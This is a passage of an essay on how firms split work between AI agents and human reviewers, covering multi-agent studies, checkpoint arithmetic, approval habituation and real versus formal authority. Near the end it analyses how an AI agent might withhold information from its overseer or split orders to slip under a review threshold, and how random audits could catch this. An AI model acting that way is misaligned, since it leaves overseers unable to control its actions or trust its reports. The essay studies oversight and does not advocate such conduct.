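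But the people who write a design rule need to understand the interactions that it replaces. In the model with c = 1, the directors could spare the managers all their messages by ordering both to choose 10, which earns the full 100. Suppose a bakery then opens next door, and shoppers who come for fruit stop buying the chain's bread. Now c is 0, and the best choice for each department is 5, which earns the chain 50. If both managers keep following the rule, the chain earns 100 + 100 − 100 − 100 = 0, even though nothing inside either department has changed.

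In a 2004 paper, the management scholars Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated designers who didn't know where the true boundaries between parts lay. When the designers cut a system too finely, improving one module disrupted the others, and performance cycled. When they cut it too coarsely, they tried fewer alternatives and settled early on an inferior design. Cutting too finely was the worse mistake, since it could stop improvement. That is a reason to start with large jobs and divide them once people know which parts are separate. Saltzer notes a related drawback of hierarchy, that the right one can be very hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible.

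### One AI agent or a team

Companies that use AI agents have to make the same choice, and researchers can compare the options by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of agents, with the same tools and budget. This comparison is almost impossible with human firms.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The members of an independent team worked alone, and software joined their answers. A centralized team had an orchestrator, an agent that assigned parts of the job, checked the results and combined them. A decentralized team debated until it reached agreement, and a hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between members. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and test, using six sets of test tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including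 GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, from worst design to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

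The changes are relative to the single agent, so the best financial teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

The financial questions divided naturally. One agent could read the news and regulations, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Every team had the same total budget as the single agent, so communication between its members left less for thinking. Kim and colleagues scored the two types of task as nearly equal in complexity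 (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for Minecraft), so the structure of the work seems to have mattered more than its complexity.

Single agents took about 7 turns per task, centralized teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. The researchers fitted a curve to these averages and estimated that a team of six would need 69 turns and a team of ten 157. That would leave hardly any budget for each agent's own reasoning.

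In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed. Error amplification on its own had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for their other measures. But teams whose members checked each other's work, or had an orchestrator check it, made 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made about 5% more.

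Teams of agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks alone. The other agents had less to correct, but the overhead of exchanging messages stayed the same. If this holds, better models give companies more reason to hand one agent a longer and broader job instead of dividing the work. That overhead would then give some support to Ngo's argument that separate AI systems would merge, even without considering management.

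I would not lean heavily on the 45%, however.

The regression term for the threshold was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the small number of test sets, although the threshold correctly predicted 94% of the results on the software and command-line tests. Those two tests used only 20 tasks per combination, and all the models date from 2025.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later study of team size, measured only cost. It had teams of agents build applications and counted tokens, the word fragments that models process and companies pay for. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight, but total use rose with every agent added, so a team of eight did not minimize the cost of the whole job. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests borrowing from the study of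 firms and weighing the benefits of each extra agent against its costs, including upkeep.

### A million steps without a mistake

Work in which each step depends on the one before can sometimes be divided, although the Minecraft results might suggest otherwise. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided such a task about as finely as possible. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models working alone usually manage five or six disks and then fail almost every time. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so even one mistake per thousand moves makes a perfect run practically impossible.

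The researchers gave every move to a fresh agent. It received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returned one move and the new position. Several agents answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the accepted move is right with probability

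p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Suppose p is 0.999. With k = 2, about one accepted move in a million is wrong, and the run succeeds about 35% of the time. With k = 3, about one in a billion is wrong, and the run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The experiment used k = 3 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and every move was correct. The system also discarded badly formatted or very long answers, because confused agents tended to produce them. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

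Voting was affordable because the pieces were small. Two agents that each write 10,000 moves will rarely produce identical lists, so a vote between them seldom reaches a decision. Under the researchers' cost formula, when p is 0.999, giving each agent 10,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as giving each agent one.

The Minecraft teams had a fixed budget, whereas Meyerson and colleagues paid for more than three million answers. Their puzzle is also unusually easy to divide into steps, because the position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step, so they had divided the work before any agent started. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, which they chose as a test of reliability.

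Voting also works only if agents make different mistakes. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both runs. Agents that shared a wrong idea of what shoppers want would mostly vote for the same mistake.

### Which work divides well

Work divides well when the people or agents doing one piece need to know little about the others, and when someone can check each piece by itself. Matching invoices is close to ideal, because each match is independent and the sums either agree or don't. Research before opening a new shop also divides well, because separate agents can look into rents, competitors and local incomes, and one reader can then weigh the findings. Long chains of dependent steps can work too, if a short record holds everything the next step needs. A firm still has to account for what it spends on passing that record along and on any human review between the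 pieces.

Negotiating with a strawberry supplier is hard to split into independent pieces, because how much the chain should pay depends on delivery times, quality and what it promised the supplier last year. Setting prices across a shop is also hard to split, since a cheap loaf may bring in people who then buy fruit. The same is true of choosing a strategy, because nobody can judge one part until the others are in place. Ngo's reading and writing for his essay were also hard to separate, because a summary of his reading would probably have left out the impressions that guided his writing.

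Much of a company's work lies between these cases, and the people doing one piece often can't see how strongly it interacts with the rest. The grocery chain could measure the interaction by experiment. Suppose c is 1 but nobody knows it, and both departments are at 5. The chain leaves one group of shops unchanged, and it earns 75. It raises only fruit to 6 in a second group and only bread to 6 in a third, and each earns 79. It raises both in a fourth group, which earns 84. Two separate gains of 4 would have made 83, so the extra 1 is c. Neither manager could run this test alone, because it needs someone with authority over both departments, who would have to repeat it whenever shoppers' habits changed.

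## The human checkpoint as the slowest step

A human checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person has reviewed or approved it. If the invoice agent's matches have to wait until Monday for approval, making the agent faster would barely help.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the general point in 1967 about machines that can speed up only part of a program. If people's steps take a fraction h of the original time and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job runs

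1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Suppose a report on a supplier used to take 100 minutes, including 10 minutes of a manager's time. AI that works 50 times faster cuts the other 90 minutes to 1.8. The report now takes 11.8 minutes, so it is only about 8.5 times faster, and the manager's part has gone from 10% of the total to 85%. AI that worked 500 times faster would bring the total down to 10.2 minutes, and no AI could push the speed-up past ten. Halving the manager's time would do more, since the report would then take 6.8 minutes, nearly 15 times faster than before. A firm that already has fast AI therefore gains most by shortening its own approvals.

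The law treats the human part as fixed, which may be too optimistic. If the manager needs 15 minutes to check an agent's report, up from 10, the speed-up falls to about 6. The law also describes a single job, but in most firms many jobs need the same manager.

### How long work waits for a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer at the grocery chain can review an average of 10 items a day. Items arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. In the standard queueing model, the average time from an item's arrival to its approval is 1/(10 − a) days, where a is the average number of arrivals per day.

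| Arrivals per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time per item | Average number of items on the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | All of it | No average, because the delay keeps growing | Grows by 2 a day |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 is an increase of less than a fifth, but items take four times as long to get through review. A reviewer with little spare time can't catch up after a bad day before the next one. The 20% idle time at 8 arrivals keeps the wait short, though a manager looking at a budget might see it as waste.

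A second reviewer helps more if the two share a queue. If two reviewers have separate queues with 9.5 arrivals each, an item takes two days to get through. If they share one queue of 19 arrivals, it takes about one day, because no item waits for one reviewer while the other is free. This only works if each can judge the other's items, and a fruit specialist may not be able to judge a lease well.

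The firm could also review only a sample. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share that will do:

share to review = (target − agent's accuracy) / ((1 − agent's accuracy) × share of errors the reviewer catches).

The paper is by one independent researcher and rests largely on simulations, but this part is simple arithmetic. Suppose the invoice agent is right 95% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the matches she checks. For 97% of matches to end up right, she has to check half of them, and for 99%, she has to check them all. The formula assumes that she picks matches at random, so a reviewer who could tell which ones were doubtful could check fewer.

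### One check or five

A firm can also ask for fewer checks per job. Suppose AI does all five steps of a job and gets each one right with probability q. A person needs 10 minutes to check any piece of work and never misses a mistake. If work fails the check, the AI redoes it, which takes no human time.

If the person checks every step, each step needs 1/q attempts on average, so a finished job takes 50/q minutes of her time. If she checks only at the end, all five steps must be right in the same attempt, which happens with probability q⁵, so the job takes 10/q⁵ minutes of her time.

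| Chance that each step is right | Checking every step | Checking once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 0.9 | 56 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 0.8 | 63 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 0.67 | 75 minutes | 74 minutes |
| 0.5 | 100 minutes | 320 minutes |

A single check takes less of the person's time whenever q⁴ is more than 1/5, which means q above about 0.67. In Simon's parable of the watchmakers, Hora did better by finishing small pieces, because the watchmakers lost their own time when a watch fell apart. Here the AI loses the time, and the firm is trying to save the person's.

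In a longer job, the person could check after every n steps, which would take 10/(n × qⁿ) minutes per step. That time is shortest with a check every 9 or 10 steps at q = 0.9, and every 99 or 100 steps at q = 0.99. So each time the AI's error rate falls by a factor of ten, the most time-efficient interval between checks grows about tenfold, even if nobody at the firm has decided to reduce oversight.

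The single check looks good if it takes no longer than checking one step and the reviewer never misses a mistake. The first assumption can be relaxed, since at q = 0.9 the single check could take up to 33 minutes and still take less time than checking every step. The second may fail because a mistake in step two may be hard to see in the output of step five. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad jobs at q = 0.9, about a quarter of the jobs she approves are wrong. But her time per approved job falls from 17 minutes to under 13 because she sends less work back, so a firm that measures only minutes would see an improvement.

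*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) includes this trade-off in an economic model of a firm. The firm assigns each step in a production sequence to a person or to AI. A run of consecutive AI steps with one human check at the end is a "chain". The expected human time for a chain is the time needed to check its last step, divided by the product of all the steps' chances of success. The end check in the table above is the case where those chances are all equal.

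In the model, firms sometimes give AI a step that a person does better. One of the paper's examples has three steps in a row:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check the AI's attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |

Using AI for the second step alone would cost 3.5/0.3, or about 11.7, against 6 for a person, because AI succeeds only 30% of the time. Choosing the cheaper option for each step separately gives the first two steps to people and the third to AI, at a total cost of 35.4. If AI does all three and a person checks only the last, the cost falls to 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. About three in four attempts fail, but each failure costs only a 4-unit check, and nobody spends 25 units on the first step. AI therefore does the second step even though a person is nearly twice as efficient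 at it, because using a person there would interrupt the chain of AI steps.

The order of the steps also affects the cost. The paper compares two orderings of the same four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the good and bad steps alternate, the firm's lowest cost is 28, which it reaches by using no AI. When the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the cost falls to about 24. As AI improves, the cheapest arrangement stays the same for a while and then changes all at once, so a firm may keep its checkpoints through several generations of AI and then remove a number of them together.

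Demirer and colleagues tested the model against records of which tasks people give to Anthropic's AI. Tasks that AI performs cluster together in workflows, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI when their neighbours do. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that firms are dropping checks to save reviewers' time. They used a language model to infer the order of tasks for one of their two datasets, but got similar results from workflows documented by practitioners.

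### What happened when programmers got faster

Software firms have the most experience with AI that outpaces its reviewers. Programmers usually propose changes to a shared program as pull requests, and a colleague reviews each one before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, an active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Because developers chose when to start using AI, the study compared the change in each one's output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues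 whose use stayed the same. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, though the result varied considerably with the statistical method.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
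| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many without commenting. The amount of careful review one person could do seems to have hardly changed, and the company found other ways to handle the rest.

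The queueing model predicts long delays in this situation, and they did occur for a while. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from the start of work to completion. That figure fell in 2026, but pull requests that got a written human review remained slower than before the surge. One in ten of those took more than about 73 hours, down from 114 at the worst point but up from 63 before the surge. The company shortened the wait by sending fewer changes to its human reviewers, and late in the period it began to approve some automatically.

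The study found no sudden fall in quality. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Some of the lost human reviews may therefore have been catching very little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so its results may be an extreme case.

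Public projects show a similar but less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. For those with signs of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source work, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

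AI tools also increase coding activity more than they increase releases of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions that users can install, by 30%.

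Comparing 180% with 30% is a little unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that agents working alone can't release software directly, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases. The fairer comparison is 140% against 30%, which is still a large drop. New apps also became more common in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

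Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more code is a poor substitute for review and decisions. In their formula, if the two inputs matter equally at first, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This limit resembles Amdahl's, but it applies to output instead of time.

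Human bottlenecks aren't the only possible explanation. Some of the extra code may have been less useful, and an app nobody wants would go unused however quickly its developers reviewed it. The researchers say their data can't separate poor quality from the time customers take to discover new apps.

Developers have also changed how they supervise. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing its output. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which saves reading time but catches only the mistakes that the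 tests cover.

Setting limits in advance helps in Amdahl's terms because a person can do it once for many jobs. But someone will still need to notice some failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate to them. The 73 experienced users they then asked about these failures judged the more severe ones harder to notice. These are opinions, not measured detection rates, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a check finds every mistake.

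By July 2026, Jarred Sumner had ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, with one engineer supervising. A port needs less supervision than most work because the original program already defines what the new one should do. Software can compare the two, so the engineer only has to review the differences. A grocery chain planning next year's strategy has no correct earlier version to check a proposal against. One successful port also doesn't show how often similar attempts fail.

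### When every step has to go right

The evidence so far makes human steps look like an obstacle that firms will try to remove, but some economists conclude that firms will value the remaining human steps more as AI takes over the others.

The argument starts with the O-ring theory of production, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest version, a product has value only if every step succeeds. Suppose a successful job is worth $1,000 and has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, so the whole job succeeds 59% of the time. If the worker on one step raises her success rate from 90% to 95%, she adds about $33 to the job's average value. Now suppose AI does each of the other four steps with 99% reliability. The same improvement adds about $48, because a mistake elsewhere is less likely to waste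 her work.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied the theory to AI in 2026. They argue that the time automation saves also matters, because workers can spend it on the remaining steps. Someone who used to do all five steps in a day can spend the whole day on one. If the extra time raises her success rate on that step from 90% to 99%, the whole job succeeds 95% of the time instead of 86%. Replacing her with AI that gets the step right 95% of the time would save her wage but lose about $38 per job, so the firm should keep her if she costs less than that.

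Charles Jones made a related argument about weak links in whole economies. If tasks can't easily replace each other, the least productive ones limit total output, even with unlimited amounts of everything else. When human work is the limit, adding more of it becomes more valuable. In the illustration based on the model by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, a 1% increase in human effort at first raises output by 0.5%. After AI doubles the amount of code, the same increase raises output by nearly 0.9%. A firm in that position would want more reviewers and should be willing to pay them more.

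*After Automation* (2026), an essay by Every, a firm that sells AI products, argues from the firm's own experience that cheap AI work increases the demand for experts. When marketers make their own images and customer service staff write code, somebody has to bring the results up to standard. The essay describes a process in which people decide what the work should be, AI does it and people judge the result. The company had almost 30 employees and says that it had more human work than ever, though it has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers. Its own figures also show an exception to this process. In one week in May 2026, its customer service agent closed 81 conversations without a person, about 40% of those that needed action.

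The economic argument is sound, but it applies to people who do a step better than AI can. A check, by contrast, is valuable only when it finds a problem. Suppose AI now does all five steps of the job and a reviewer catches 80% of bad results. Each bad result that gets through costs the firm $1,000, and the reviewer's 10 minutes cost $10.

| Chance that each AI step is right | Chance that the job is bad | Average value of the check |
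|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | $328 |
| 0.99 | 4.9% | $39 |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | $4 |

The check becomes less valuable as the AI improves, and at 99.9% reliability the firm saves money by dropping it. The O-ring argument therefore gives firms a reason to keep a buyer who negotiates with the strawberry supplier better than an agent would, but much less reason to keep a manager who approves what the agent negotiated.

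Rare disasters can change the calculation. Suppose one bad job in a hundred costs $1 million instead of $1,000. At 99.9% reliability per step, the check is then worth about $44, and the firm should keep it. The check is worth that much only if the reviewer notices disasters as often as ordinary mistakes. If she misses all of them, it is worth $4 again. Costs that fall on customers or the public don't enter the firm's calculation unless a court or regulator makes the firm pay.

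## Who decides when a person only signs off

Suppose the grocery chain keeps a manager to approve whatever its purchasing agent negotiates. She can refuse any deal, but if she knows only what the agent has told her, the agent has more or less made the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyze this problem in human organizations, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their directors, and that top executives may dominate the directors but often approve their divisions' projects without question.

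### A superior who doesn't know

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, whatever he suggests. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because some projects are bad enough that choosing at random would be a mistake.

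She accepts because his favourite is usually fairly good for her too. If her own favourite would earn B, his earns αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. By accepting she gets αB, and by refusing she gets nothing. His choice therefore goes through with probability (1 − E)e, and his share of all the decisions made is

(1 − E)e / (E + (1 − E)e).

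Suppose the chain's manager has 30 hours a week to investigate proposals and needs an hour for each. Her subordinate is informed 90% of the time.

| Proposals per week | E | Decisions she makes | Decisions he makes | His share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 37.5% |
| 150 | 0.2 | 30 | 108 | 78% |
| 1,500 | 0.02 | 30 | 1,323 | 98% |

In the last row, she works as hard and makes as many decisions as in the first, and she keeps all her rights. She has lost real authority only because the number of proposals grew while her hours stayed the same.

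She could work longer hours, but in the model she also has less reason to as the subordinate improves. Her gain from becoming informed is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, that is 0.6B when he is informed half the time and 0.24B when he is informed 95% of the time. A superior who stops looking closely at a capable subordinate's work may be using her time sensibly.

Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a supplier's offer would earn the chain $1,000 a day in its best version and an average of $800 a day in the version the subordinate proposes. Each day the manager investigates, she has a 10% chance of finding the best version, but the chain earns nothing. Another day of investigating therefore costs $800 and brings a 10% chance of an extra $200 for every day that remains. That is worth doing only if the offer has more than 40 days left to run, so she should sign a one-month deal without investigating.

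### An AI as the subordinate

An AI agent can produce 1,500 proposals a week, and its speed shortens the time in which a competitor might take the same offer. Both lower E. AI also weakens one of the best arguments for leaving subordinates alone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a person investigates less if the boss is likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole concluded that a firm should give each boss more subordinates than she can follow closely, because an overloaded boss can't interfere much and her subordinates know it. An AI agent's effort depends mostly on its training, instructions and computing budget. A firm that supervises it loosely still saves the manager's time, but has less reason to expect more initiative.

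The manager also knows less about an AI agent's interests than about a human buyer's. Suppose 95% of proposals are good and each good one is worth $1,000. Approving everything unread is then profitable as long as a bad proposal costs less than $19,000 on average. If the buyer is human, she has some idea what the bad 5% look like. The buyer may favour suppliers who are pleasant to deal with, but probably won't sign something that could bankrupt the company. For an AI agent, she has mainly its track record, and a thousand routine orders are weak evidence of what it will do with an unusual one.

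A capable subordinate may also have less reason to keep his superior informed. In the model, he expects to get a fraction e of his best outcome if she stays ignorant, and a fraction β if she learns enough to choose for herself. He gains by helping her investigate only if β is greater than e. If he is informed 90% of the time, he gains only if her choice would suit him more than 90% as well as his own. An AI agent may have no such preferences, and developers can train it to report fully. But if its aims differed from hers, it would have more reason to withhold information as it became more competent.

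A person's right to reverse a decision still has some effect, even when she rarely uses it. Aghion and Tirole warn against measuring a boss's authority by how often she overrules people, since subordinates don't propose what they expect her to refuse. An AI agent can respond the same way if its instructions, memory or training include what she has refused before. The threat of being caught is harder to rely on. If she investigates 2% of proposals, a subordinate who wants to slip a bad one through is deterred only if he would lose more than 49 times as much when caught as he gains when he isn't. Losing a job and a reputation can be that bad for a person, but it is unclear what would be for an AI agent.

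Decisions also get more expensive to reverse with time. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the superior can stop him later at a cost. She steps in only when the better option beats his by more than that cost. If cancelling a supply contract costs $5,000, she will leave in place a contract that is $3,000 worse than the alternative. Once an agent has rearranged deliveries and advertising around the contract, cancelling it costs more, whether or not anyone intended that.

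### What approvals look like in practice

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, because their agents often stop to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work that follows one message from the user.

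Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people oversee agents, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more help. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with oversight. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A model made those classifications, and it tended to overstate human involvement.

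In August Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission. This rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people refuse dangerous requests. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

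An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it let through. On 14 August the company made this check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, instead of asking the user. The company sells the product and benefits when agents run longer. The testers were not protecting their own work, so programmers guarding a real system might do better, but they would have to do several times better to come close to the check's rate.

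Reviews of finished code show a slower version of the same decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' contributions to public software projects. They approved 27.9% of these contributions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human contributions in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the study didn't measure code quality directly.

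Programmers who review code carefully don't necessarily look closely at the actions they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, too similar to establish a difference. Programmers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't review approvals more closely or use more safeguards to compensate. Those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These results are self-reported, but it seems unlikely that many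 people would exaggerate their carelessness.

Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the user enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

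People pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its individual requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This is close to people keeping the goal while AI does the tasks, and it is the best evidence so far that people can keep real authority over aims while AI does most of the work.

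Counting a choice between approaches as a person's planning decision may overstate that person's control. When Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason is to offer such a choice (35% of these stops). The person who picks an approach has made a planning decision, but the agent decided which approaches to offer. Drexler's arrangement has the same problem, because people choose among options that AI services have prepared.

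### What the law reserves to people

Company law mostly protects formal authority. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system can't be a director there. But the rule doesn't restrict where proposals come from, so a board could approve an AI system's strategy at every meeting and still comply with the rule.

Directors have a duty to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute presentation from the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. The next year, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and many did. The state also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports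 from employees and carefully chosen experts. The provision on experts refers to persons, so it is unclear whether directors may likewise rely on an AI system. An officer could, however, present the system's analysis in her own report.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating real authority. It requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that human overseers can understand their limits, override their results, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of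 regulated products such as machinery.

An agent that buys strawberries would fall outside these rules. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't automatically high-risk. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems meant to run largely without people. Even where the rules apply, they don't limit how many decisions one person may oversee. A trained overseer with a working stop button and 1,500 cases a week would still be in the last row of the manager's table.

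### AI systems in the boardroom

Two organizations outside these jurisdictions have given AI systems board roles. In February 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would join its board as a non-voting observer. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its system, SKAI, would be a voting member of its board. Delaware's rule would forbid SKAI's appointment but not Aiden Insight's.

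SKAI's vote may matter less than it appears to, because one vote on a board of nine changes the result only when the other eight split evenly, and boards rarely vote that way. A non-voting observer can have more influence if it analyses the board's papers and most of the directors rely on its summary, because it may then affect all nine votes. Directors also normally have duties that a court can enforce against their money and reputation. An AI system has neither, so responsibility for SKAI's vote has to rest with the people who appointed it or who run it.

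An AI system's seat on a board is weak evidence of influence, since the organization gets publicity from the appointment even if its directors ignore the advice. A better test would be how often the board departs from the system's recommendations, and whether the directors who disagree have their own information. If the company's executives use the same system to prepare their proposals, the board could get the system's opinion from both sources and mistake this for independent agreement.

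### What the manager needs besides a signature

To keep the chain's goal, the manager with 30 hours and 1,500 proposals has to spend her hours on the decisions that affect it most. If the agent picks those decisions, it controls what she gets to decide, so a rule the agent doesn't control should pick them. Sending her every order above $10,000 is simple, but an agent that learns that large orders wait for days may place six orders of $9,000 instead. She could guard against this by spending 10 of her hours on proposals picked at random. If 1% of the agent's proposals share the same fault, a year of these checks has about a 99.5% chance of catching at least one, provided she recognizes the fault when she sees it. The checks won't stop any particular bad deal, but they could show her that the rule needs changing.

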